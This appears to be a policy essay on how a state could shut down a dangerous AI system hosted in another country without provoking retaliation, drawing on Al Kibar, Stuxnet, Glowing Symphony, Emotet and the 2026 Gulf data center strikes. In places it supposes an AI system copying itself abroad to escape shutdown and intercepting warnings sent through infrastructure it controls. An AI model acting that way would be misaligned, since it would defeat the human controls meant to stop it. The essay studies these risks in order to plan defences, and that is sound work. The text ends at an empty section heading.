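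The Israelis planned the strike so that Assad could ignore it. Military psychologists who had profiled him for years thought he might not retaliate if Israel did not publicly claim credit. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". They chose a narrow air attack over a broad one, on a site so remote that few Syrians would notice. The ministers who approved the strike noted in writing that it might start a war. Shortly after midnight on September 6, eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

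Syria's state news agency announced the next day that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land and damaged nothing. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the UN still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Israel asked Egypt and Jordan to make no public statements, and the US government said nothing until it briefed Congress in April 2008. Syria never struck back, and by February 2008 it was holding indirect peace talks with Israel.

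### How much the silence mattered

Israeli officials credit their silence for Assad's restraint, but he had other reasons for it. Syria's armed forces were much weaker than Israel's. Neither Syria nor Iraq had retaliated militarily after earlier strikes that Israel promptly acknowledged. When Israel bombed a camp near Damascus in October 2003, Syria complained to the Security Council. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and announced the attack a day later, Iraq was already fighting Iran.

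The silence had a clearer effect on other governments. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the 2007 strike drew almost no international comment or criticism, though governments may have known too little to comment. A host has one less reason to retaliate if no foreign governments are urging it to stand firm.

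Assad also could not have complained about the loss of the reactor without admitting that Syria had broken its commitments, because it had never declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His government cleaned up the site before letting inspectors in for a single day in June 2008. Few hosts would have such a good reason to keep quiet about a disabled data center, because running one is legal. A host might have one if it had hidden an AI project from its allies or ignored its own engineers' warnings that a system was getting out of control.

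Israel acknowledged the strike in March 2018, and its military argued that the attack had prevented further escalation, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018). The IAEA had long thought the building was very likely a reactor, but confirmed this only in September 2026, after Assad had fallen and Syria's new government had opened its old nuclear sites. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 73 metric tons of uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor a serious proliferation concern but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". Two days later the agency's board closed the case (Reuters, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

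Israel was right about the building it bombed in Syria in 2007, but inspectors took 19 years to confirm this, and could do so only after the government in Damascus changed. A state that silently destroyed the computers running a dangerous AI system might wait as long for anyone to confirm that the danger was real.

### Why rivals may hide an attack together

The political scientist Austin Carson gives a general explanation for such silences in *Secret Wars* (2018). One of his main cases is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. American intelligence overheard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington kept the secret because it feared that the American public would demand a wider war if it learned that Russians were shooting down American planes.

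In Carson's account, leaders on both sides want to keep a conflict limited but know that hawks at home could make this difficult. A government that is publicly humiliated must respond or look weak, but if the same loss stays private, it can decide whether a response is worth the risk. Both sides help limit the conflict when the attacker stays silent and the victim does not expose it. Each can also take the other's discretion as a sign that it does not want a bigger war.

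This works only if both governments want to avoid a war and the people who know the secret keep it. The victim also has to understand the attack well enough to see that it is limited. Assad could tell within hours that the Israelis had hit one building and left. He knew what had stood there and why Israel objected to it, so he needed no explanation. A host that loses a data center may not know what the machines were doing or whether more attacks are coming. An enemy preparing a first strike would also say nothing, so silence would do little to reassure the host.

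### Stuxnet and Iran's supposed reply

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that have to spin very fast without wobbling. Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers that set their speed. It spun the centrifuges too fast, later slowed them almost to a stop, and showed the operators normal readings throughout, so centrifuges broke for no visible reason. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in June 2012 that Iranian engineers came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. For months, Iran does not seem to have known that anyone was attacking it.

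Private companies then exposed the worm, and Iran's government could no longer deny the attack, though it could still play down the damage. The worm had spread beyond Natanz, and in June 2010 a small Belarusian security firm found it while helping a customer in Iran. Over the next few months, researchers elsewhere worked out what it did to centrifuges. In September, Iranian officials admitted that it had infected about 30,000 computers but denied that it had done serious damage. On November 29, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that it had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

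Many accounts describe two later cyberattacks as Iran's retaliation for Stuxnet. One was the Iranian campaign against American banks' websites, which began in December 2011 and became almost weekly in September 2012. The other came on August 15, 2012, when the Shamoon malware erased data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Loudermilk (2019) wrote in *Iran Crisis Moves Into Cyberspace* that Tehran had retaliated against the United States through cyberspace before. The best public evidence of Iran's motives is an April 2013 NSA memo, which The Intercept published in 2015.

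| Claim | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges | The code fits the layout at Natanz, and inspectors' reports suggest that Iran replaced about that many around the turn of 2010 | Iran's centrifuges often failed anyway, so the number is an estimate | Strong for damage, moderate for the number |
| The United States and Israel built Stuxnet | Sanger's interviews with officials | Neither government has officially admitted it | Fairly strong |
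| Iran attacked the banks because of Stuxnet | In the memo, the NSA cites intercepted communications about retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector | Those activities went beyond Stuxnet, and the hackers blamed an anti-Islamic film | Moderate |
| Iran attacked Aramco because of Stuxnet | The timing, and Iran's wish to show that it could do similar damage | The NSA linked the attack to one on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, and the group that claimed it complained about Saudi policy | Weak |

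If the bank attacks were a reply, secrecy only delayed Iran's retaliation. Sanger's article did not set off the attacks, which began six months before it appeared, though they became frequent three months after it. The attacks were also mild, and Iran could deny responsibility because the hackers worked for private companies. After an emergency shutdown, a host might likewise accept the loss in public and have its hackers retaliate a year later. The acting state therefore could not infer from a quiet first week that the host would not retaliate.

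Stuxnet may also have taken the place of a more destructive attack. Sanger reported that one American aim was to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, call this kind of effect "Pressure Release". They argue that the same tools can calm one situation and inflame another, depending on the political conditions. The United States and Iran were hostile in 2010 but not close to war. A host state would take a much greater risk by keeping quiet about a cyberattack on a data center during a military standoff.

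### An outage that everyone notices

Al Kibar was in the desert, and very few Syrian officials knew it existed. When a large data center goes down, its customers find out within minutes. After the fire in Daejeon, South Koreans could not use the post office's online bank, and when the cooling failed near Chicago, futures traders around the world saw their screens freeze. No government could have denied that these outages happened. Companies that monitor internet traffic can also detect a large outage from abroad, and a foreign cloud provider has to explain the outage to shareholders and to customers in other countries.

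The host may still be able to hide the cause. If the acting state cuts the power or cooling, the host can plausibly blame a technical fault for days or weeks, and the operator may believe that explanation. It becomes less plausible with each additional site that fails, and is untenable after an explosion. The host cannot control whether a software attack becomes public, because any customer or security company that obtains the code can publish an analysis, as happened with Stuxnet.

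An acting state and a host could plausibly conceal the loss of a data center that only trains its owner's AI models. Such a site has no outside customers, so hardly anyone except its staff and its electricity supplier might notice that it had stopped. The two states could not conceal the loss of a site that hospitals and ministries also depend on, and that is where public pressure to retaliate would be greatest.

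### Telling the government but not the public

Complete silence would also defeat the purpose of an emergency shutdown, because the host's engineers would try to restart the dangerous machines. Other governments with copies of the same AI system would not know to check them.

Silence would also make the host more suspicious, even of an honest state. In the earlier worked example, the host began with a 10% estimate that the outage was an emergency shutdown, and notice was 4 times as likely in an emergency as in sabotage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of states in a real emergency give notice and 20% of saboteurs do. Silence then follows 20% of emergencies and 80% of acts of sabotage, so it is a quarter as likely in an emergency. The host's odds that the outage was an emergency fall from 1:9 to 1:36, or about 3%.

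The acting state could instead explain itself privately to the host's leaders and say nothing in public, so that the host isn't forced to respond to a public insult. Israel appears to have tried this in 2007. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that Olmert asked the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attack, and that Olmert would not draw attention to the strike if Assad did not. Makovsky also describes Olmert briefing Erdogan in London in October 2007 about the strike and Israel's motives.

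But more people would have to know the secret than in 2007. The host's leaders would need to tell the operator to keep certain machines off, and the operator would need to tell its engineers. Legislators also expect to be told about such things. Makovsky writes that members of the congressional intelligence committees were upset that nobody had briefed them about Al Kibar, and that details were leaking before the official briefing. If the public learned of a private understanding over a data center, the host's leaders would appear to have helped cover up an attack on their own country. They might then feel obliged to retaliate more harshly than if the acting state had spoken openly on the first night.

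A host that did not believe the private explanation could also publish it. The acting state would then have admitted to disabling the data center without having prepared a justification for anyone else, including its allies.

### What people want after an attack

Carson's theory depends on public knowledge putting pressure on leaders. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving people invented news stories that differ in one or two details and asking how their country should respond.

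A 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks than for attacks with conventional or nuclear weapons. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon's online labor market, and each person read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's 2018 slides for the research company NSI list nine versions of an attack on a power plant, combining three methods (hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Kreps and Schneider reported on the political science site Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported air strikes in response to hacking, 55% in response to conventional weapons and 62% in response to nuclear weapons.

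Hacking a data center should therefore provoke less anger than bombing it, even if the damage is the same. A gap of 13 percentage points is useful to the acting state but doesn't guarantee that the host state will hold back. The 42% figure also concerns mass death, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to an outage that closes government offices for a week and kills nobody.

Researchers disagree about how much support for retaliation depends on the harm done. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television reports of cyberattacks on infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel, and only lethal attacks produced strong support for retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but will go further as economic damage and deaths rise.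 Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied an attack's method, scale and covertness (how certain the government was about who did it, and how soon it knew). They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale, and concluded that covertness mattered most.

If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, an acting state gains less than it hopes from keeping the damage small, and it also loses something by identifying itself, because the host then knows immediately and with certainty whom to punish. The other two studies are more encouraging for a limited shutdown, provided nobody dies when the hospitals lose their computers.

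Publicity also matters because people rarely demand retaliation for something they have not heard of. Russian spies entered American government networks through a software update from the company SolarWinds, a breach that was discovered in 2020. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 48% of Americans surveyed had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it, which may help explain why few wanted to escalate. Far more people would hear about an outage that stopped their own email.

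### Does an obvious lie help?

A government can also deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out. *Denying the Obvious* tests such denials in three experiments on Americans. All participants read that a foreign navy had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that there was evidence of who did it. Some then read that the foreign government claimed responsibility, and the others read that it denied any involvement.

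In the main experiment, with 954 people, observers identified the attackers as Iranian. Iran's denial lowered the desire for escalation by almost 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and support for air strikes fell by 22%. Some people believed the denial or at least doubted that Iran was responsible, which explained about 32% of the effect. People also worried less about America's reputation, which explained about 22%, and felt less insulted, which explained about 10%. In a second experiment, with 477 people, the accused country was Qatar, which is friendlier to the United States, and the effect was about 50% larger.

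Denial helps most when people can still believe it. The third experiment, with 492 people, returned to Iran but added evidence from satellite images, eyewitnesses and other governments' intelligence. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, also found no significant difference between Russia admitting the attack and denying it.

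An acting state that announces an emergency shutdown is claiming responsibility, which was the worse position for attackers in these experiments. But the attackers in the stories gave no reason for sinking the tankers, and few reasons would have satisfied an American reader. A claim of responsibility that came with evidence of a runaway AI system, an apology and an offer to pay for the damage might produce a very different reaction, though it might also sound like an excuse.

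### How Chinese leaders could step back

A host's leaders can make restraint harder for themselves by calling an incident a provocation. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, ran two survey experiments in China and studied how the Chinese public reacted to American naval patrols in the South China Sea. When people saw an incident as a provocation, they were more likely to disapprove of the Chinese government if it failed to take tough action. This was true whether the provocation was recent, remembered, exaggerated or hypothetical. If Beijing called the disabling of a data center a provocation on the first evening, it would face more disapproval for accepting an innocent explanation on the third. Hu Xijin's demand that China treat a strike as a declaration of war would make restraint difficult even on the first evening.

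Leaders also have ways to lower the pressure. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They found that leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of using force, describing China as peaceful, accepting UN mediation, or stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats could instead make the public more hostile.

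An acting state could make some of these exits easier to use. It could agree early to UN mediation. It could also tolerate sanctions, even unfair ones, because they would let Beijing respond without using force. The message explaining the shutdown should not include threats about what would happen if China retaliated. This may be hard because the acting state's own military may want such a threat included to deter retaliation.

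A territorial dispute with Japan is still very different from an outage at a Chinese AI company. Survey respondents knew what the dispute was about, and China could back down by leaving things as they were. After a shutdown, backing down would mean accepting that a foreign government had already damaged a Chinese site and might want it to stay off.

### Officers and leaders

The people who decide whether to retaliate may be more aggressive than ordinary citizens. Weiss, who also worked on the Chinese provocation study, compared five surveys and found Chinese elites and internet users more hawkish than the general public. But leaders know things that survey respondents don't, such as how well their forces would do in a war, and some of that knowledge should make them more cautious.

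The study closest to military decision-making is *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026). In it, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, read about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The story varied in whether the attack was armed or cyber, and in whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response from a list ranging from doing nothing to physically attacking the state responsible.

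After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Some of this gap arises because the study counted more of the possible responses to a cyberattack as escalation. Any physical attack in response to a cyberattack counted, but after an armed attack, a physical attack counted only if it hit a state behind the insurgents rather than the insurgents who attacked. To account for this, Sukin and Hedgecock calculated how often random choices would have led to escalation. After a cyberattack by the group that Iran sponsored, random choices would have led to escalation 43% of the time, and 54% of the cadets escalated. After an armed attack by the same group, random choices would have done so 29% of the time, and 9% of the cadets escalated.

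The cadets responded more mildly to deniable attacks, though. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the sponsored group attacked, only 7% did, even though most cadets who read about the group thought its ties to Iran were strong. An acting state that openly disabled a data center would give up this protection. About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack chose to answer it with physical force, so even a shutdown done entirely through software could lead to a physical attack.

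Time pressure could make a real government more aggressive than these studies suggest. Rathbun and Pomeroy's *Shooting From the Hip* used an experiment and records of American Cold War officials and found that gut reactions favor deterrence, while careful thought favors diplomacy. The cadets could read their story in peace, but a cabinet that meets an hour after its ministries go offline must decide under pressure, and the first proposal it hears may come from a general who wants to show strength.

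None of these experiments involved an AI emergency, so participants did not have to judge whether an attacker was telling the truth about a danger to everyone. A better test would describe a foreign state that has disabled a data center and vary whether it explains itself, whether the host's own experts confirm the explanation, and whether anyone has died. Participants should include officials and military officers as well as the public. If the experts' confirmation mattered much more than the explanation, the foreign state would do better to spend its first hours helping the host's engineers examine the machines than drafting a press statement.

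## Operation Glowing Symphony: whether to warn the host government

An acting state could explain itself to the host before the shutdown as well as after it. In 2016 American officials argued for weeks over whether to warn host governments before the US military hacked servers in other countries, some of them allies, to attack the Islamic State's propaganda. The attack, called Operation Glowing Symphony, did far less harm than disabling a data center would. But the public knows which officials wanted to warn the hosts and why others did not, which is unusual for a secret operation.

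### What Cyber Command did on foreign servers

US Cyber Command, which attacks and defends computer networks for the American military, set up a task force against the Islamic State in May 2016. The task force's orders did not limit where in the world it could pursue the group's networks, according to *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018). The Islamic State used commercial hosting services, and the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria where the group's videos might be stored. That figure comes from *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), a Washington Post article based on interviews with about a dozen current and former officials.

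From November 2016 the hackers logged in with administrators' passwords, deleted material such as battlefield videos and locked the propagandists out of their accounts. They also caused faults meant to look like ordinary IT trouble, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, an entry in a legal database kept by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. A state planning an emergency shutdown should not disguise its actions this way, because a host that later found out would have good reason to doubt everything else the acting state told it.

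### Who wanted to tell the hosts

CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, wanted to notify host governments, especially allies. They feared that hosts who weren't warned would cooperate less on policing, intelligence and counterterrorism. One former official told Nakashima to "think how we would react" if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

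Defense Secretary Ashton Carter opposed warning host governments, along with General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led Cyber Command. They argued that the military already had the authority to act without telling anyone, and the Pentagon insisted that there would be no harmful side effects. They also worried that a leak could tip off the Islamic State and help other adversaries discover Cyber Command's methods.

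So the officials who would have to work with the host governments afterward wanted to warn them, and the officials responsible for the attack did not. A government facing an AI emergency would probably split the same way, but with hours rather than weeks to decide.

Cyber Command had meant to start at the end of September, but the order authorizing the operation is dated November 8. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reports that at least one agency formally objected and that the dispute reached the cabinet. Part of the dispute was unrelated to host states, because intelligence officials wanted to keep watching the militants' accounts rather than destroy them. In its declassified *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, the command complained that the time spent on these objections had kept it from acting as originally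 planned, but it also called closely coordinated notification, where required, "paramount to operational success".

Frustration with the delay helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen the rules in 2018, so fewer agencies now have to review such operations. Diplomats may therefore have less chance to insist on a warning, and an American shutdown of a foreign data center would be more likely to surprise the host government.

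About 15 countries received notice, but Cyber Command acted in only five or six. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* treats those five or six as a third of the 15. If that is right, about ten governments learned of a secret operation that never reached their countries, and any of them could have leaked it. Waiting until the list of targets was final would have avoided this.

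It is unclear whether anyone leaked word of the operation. American intelligence overheard some militants who had no idea what was happening to their accounts, which suggests that no warning had reached them. But a mostly redacted passage in Cyber Command's review mentions an adversary that "exploited" some opportunity. Marks's *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS* suggests that this might be a state such as Russia or Iran spying on the operation, while CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* takes it to be the Islamic State. The unredacted text does not connect the passage to the notices.

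Fifteen governments is a small sample. Even if each had an 18% chance of leaking, there would be about a 5% chance that all 15 kept the secret. Washington also presumably chose which governments to tell partly by how much it trusted them.

### How allies took it

Germany was the hardest case. By the time Cyber Command wanted to delete files from a server there, Edward Snowden's disclosures had already caused a quarrel over American interception of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone calls. Smeets (2019), in *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, writes that the German government received notice "in some fashion" but that nobody asked for its consent in advance, which caused much frustration. Germany does not appear to have protested in public.

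This is only mildly reassuring, because Germany was also an enemy of the Islamic State and lost nothing it wanted to keep. A host whose hospitals and ministries had gone offline would have far more to complain about, and might not agree that the AI system was dangerous.

Other allies might take offense even earlier than Germany did. According to *A Transatlantic Dialogue on Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, Smeets and Kaminska, 2019), France considers its sovereignty violated as soon as another state's hostile operation gets into French computers, even if nothing has stopped working. If the acting state broke in first and warned Paris an hour before the shutdown, France would already have a grievance. But France usually avoids naming attackers in public to keep its options for responding open, so it might be more willing than most states to hear an explanation in private.

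German thinking has also changed. The government introduced a cybersecurity bill in June 2026, and members of parliament are now debating when German agencies may themselves act against attackers' computers. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, repeats a warning that attackers can lay false trails, causing countermeasures to hit uninvolved parties. German officials who have considered this problem for their own operations would presumably ask a foreign government how sure it was that it had identified the right machines.

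### Warning a host about an AI system

A leak in 2016 would have done little harm. About a month into the operation, American intelligence officers concluded that its effect was short-lived at best, because the Islamic State restored its material or moved it to new servers. The hackers could then target the new servers. A dangerous AI system that moved to new servers might be impossible to find again.

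A warned host could refuse. The acting state would then have to give up or go ahead anyway, and going ahead after a refusal would probably anger the host more than never having asked. The host could also decide that a system that frightens a rival is worth keeping, and have its intelligence service copy it. Or it could move the system to a military site, out of reach. Even a host that agreed would have to tell the operator, whose staff might tell others.

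The warning might also reach the AI system. If the host's ministries keep their email in the same data center, a warning sent to the foreign minister could pass through machines that the system controls. Officials might ask an assistant built on the same model to summarize the message. An ambassador could deliver the warning on paper, but the officials who received it would still need to discuss it with each other, and a government may not know which of its systems run in which building, as the Daejeon fire showed.

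If the host gets no warning, it learns of the shutdown from its own alarms, and its hospitals have no time to prepare. If the acting state is an ally, the host's officials will also ask why it did not trust them.

Smeets also warns that hackers choose which countries to route their operations through, and that Russia has good reason to choose American allies that would object to American forces acting in their networks. An AI system that could copy itself abroad, or a company that wanted to protect one, might likewise choose host countries that respond slowly and are easily offended.

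### A worked example of the choice

The numbers in this example are invented. "Misreading" means that the host believes the shutdown is sabotage or an attack and acts on that belief, which is less common than merely suspecting it. Suppose a misreading does 100 units of harm and has a 30% chance of happening if the host isn't warned. The expected harm from not warning the host is then 0.30 × 100 = 30 units.

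A warning cuts the chance of misreading to 10%, for an expected loss of 10. But with probability *q* the warning leaks and the shutdown fails, for a loss of 60. The total expected loss from warning is 10 + 60*q*, which is less than 30 if *q* is below one third.

More generally, the acting state should warn the host if *q* times the harm from a failed shutdown is less than the reduction in the chance of a misreading times the harm from a misreading.

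| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of misreading, without and with warning | Cost of misreading | Cost of failure | Warn if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30%, 10% | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| More dangerous AI system | 30%, 10% | 100 | 200 | 10% |
| AI system that could kill millions | 30%, 10% | 100 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Host already in a military crisis | 30%, 10% | 250 | 60 | 83% |
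| Both costs ten times higher | 30%, 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 33% |
| Host that seldom believes warnings | 30%, 25% | 100 | 60 | 8% |

Higher stakes alone do not favor either choice, because only the ratio of the possible harm from warning to the possible harm from not warning matters. This makes the decision hardest with a nuclear-armed rival. A misreading could start a nuclear war, which is a strong reason to warn. But the rival is also less likely to believe the warning and more likely to refuse or to copy the system. The decision then depends on comparing two catastrophes whose severity nobody can estimate with any confidence.

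The example understates the case for warning because it leaves out the possibility that the host agrees. Suppose 40% of warned hosts switch the system off themselves, with no loss, and the original numbers apply to the other 60%. The expected loss from warning is then 0.6 × (10 + 60*q*), which stays below 30 until *q* reaches two thirds. A good chance of consent can therefore justify warning despite a considerable risk of a leak.

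Warning more hosts also raises the chance of a leak. If each of 15 governments has a 3% chance of leaking, and they leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or about 37%. That would be too high in the starting case. But saying nothing would risk a misreading in 15 capitals instead of one. Having many hosts is therefore a reason to start with the governments whose misreading would do the most harm, and not in itself a reason to warn none of them.

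### Between a full warning and none

An acting state could warn the host ten minutes beforehand, rather than a day beforehand or not at all. That would leave too little time for a cabinet meeting or a debate with the operator. Governments have sometimes given an opponent hours of warning before a missile strike so that people could take cover, but an AI system could use those hours to copy itself elsewhere. Even ten minutes may be too long. If the system's files total one terabyte, copying them out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

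Warning only the host's leader reduces the number of people who could leak. The leader could then tell the armed forces to hold back once the alarms began, which may be the greatest benefit of a warning. But leaders seldom take such calls alone, and one who did would probably need a technical adviser to check the claim.

The acting state could warn the host without naming the location. This works poorly in a country with one large AI data center, where everyone would guess the target, and elsewhere it might alarm the operators of every site. The acting state could instead send an encrypted statement of the location and its reasons an hour before the shutdown, then release the key as the shutdown happens. The host could then confirm that the reasons were not made up afterward, although a careful saboteur could prepare a false statement just as easily.

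If the acting state tells the host government just as the operation begins, nobody has time to leak the plan, and the host learns the cause of the outages as they start. However, hospitals get no time to prepare, and an official with authority has to be available to take the call. The acting state would also have to stay in contact, because a host that heard nothing after the first call might mistake the next outage for a new attack. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* found that communication was adequate during planning but waned once the operation was under way.

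With more invented numbers, a compromise can beat both extremes.

| Choice | Chance of misreading | Chance that a leak ruins the shutdown | Expected cost if failure costs 60 | Expected cost if failure costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30% | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| A day's warning | 10% | 40% | 34 | 90 |
| Ten minutes' warning | 15% | 5% | 18 | 25 |
| Telling at the moment of action | 20% | 0% | 20 | 20 |

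A short warning is best when a failed shutdown would be bad but tolerable. As the AI system becomes more dangerous, it becomes better to tell the host at the moment of action. A full day's warning makes sense only if the acting state trusts the host to keep the secret, and such a host might be willing to carry out the shutdown itself.

C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that Cyber Command proposed passing some Islamic State targets to allies for the allies to act on. Officials had found that allies sometimes had better access or fewer legal restrictions. For an emergency shutdown of a data center, the natural partner is the host state, whose engineers can enter the building.

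### The police action against Emotet

Police used this approach in January 2021 against Emotet, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Emotet spread through email attachments, and its owners sold other gangs access to the infected machines, which the gangs used for theft and extortion. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that Emotet ran on several hundred servers around the world. Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of these servers and shut the network down from inside.

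According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police working with the FBI replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a file they had written. Infected computers elsewhere downloaded the file during an update that the criminals had already programmed, and the file cut those computers off from the criminals. About 1.6 million computers had been infected. The FBI also told authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised IP addresses in their territory, many more countries than took part in the operation.

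Each participating government knew who was tampering with the servers on its soil because its own police were involved. Several conditions made this possible, and an AI emergency might lack most of them.

The Emotet investigators had plenty of time. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) relays a German police statement that the investigation began in August 2018 and first identified servers in Germany. Germany and the Netherlands led the operation, which took more than two years, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated it, and the partners could use legal procedures they already knew.

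The eight countries also agreed about the target. Running Emotet was a crime in all of them, and no hospital or ministry relied on it, so everyone except its owners welcomed the shutdown. An AI system, by contrast, may belong to one of the host's most valuable companies or to the host government itself. The eight countries were also already used to working together. Neither Russia nor China was among them, and taking down a botnet with its main servers in either country would have been much harder.

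The police could also have tolerated failure. If the criminals had learned of the plan and moved their servers, the police could have started again. In terms of the worked example, a leak would have done little harm, so the police could tell many partners. They have since repeated the approach on a larger scale. In Operation Endgame in May 2024, investigators targeted several malware families at once and seized 100 servers, with help from Portugal, Ukraine, Switzerland and four other countries, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024).

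Governments could create some of these conditions before an AI emergency. The reviewers of Glowing Symphony recommended a standing agreement with allies on coordinating cyber operations, and Smeets has suggested memoranda of understanding that cover attacks as well as defense. A version for AI could specify which officials in each country may order a shutdown, which engineers can carry it out, and what evidence they need to see first. Third-country hosts would be the most likely to agree, as they would be with a shutdown switch under their own control.

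## The Gulf in 2026: data centers hosted in third countries

A third-country host may be the easiest government to reach an agreement with before an emergency, but other governments usually have an interest in the site too. In March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Amazon, an American company, owned them, and local banks and ministries depended on them. Iran justified the attacks by citing the American military.

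### What the drones broke

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

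Amazon first told customers that connectivity and power problems had caused the outage, and confirmed the drone strikes only later, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. As in Daejeon, some of the loss came from efforts to contain the damage. Firefighters shut off the power and the backup generators while they put out the fires, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage.

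Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers who use several can keep running if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. About 60 Amazon services failed, including rented computers, file storage and databases. *When the Cloud Meets the Ground* (2026), by the Emirati think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, reports that the mobile apps of two large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD, went offline, as did the ride and delivery app Careem. Some companies lost both their main and backup systems. The think tank also blames technical failures for the two-day closure of the stock market, though the war alone would have been enough reason to close it.

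The host governments were also customers of these data centers. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that the damage affected services used by government entities. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* cites company material saying that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to Amazon's Bahrain region since 2019.

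Six months later, the outage continued. On September 3, the database company MongoDB marked it as resolved to tidy up its status page, but told customers that it "remains ongoing" (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)). On September 15, Amazon said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two (Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026)). By then, most customers in the UAE had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

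Iran claimed further attacks on Amazon in Bahrain during those months, so the first drones may not have caused all of the loss there. But early estimates were too optimistic. In March, *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described the damage as moderate. An acting state might bomb only the cooling equipment and sincerely promise the host that the servers would survive, but a fire, a flood and a few months without repairs could still destroy them.

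### Iran's changing reasons

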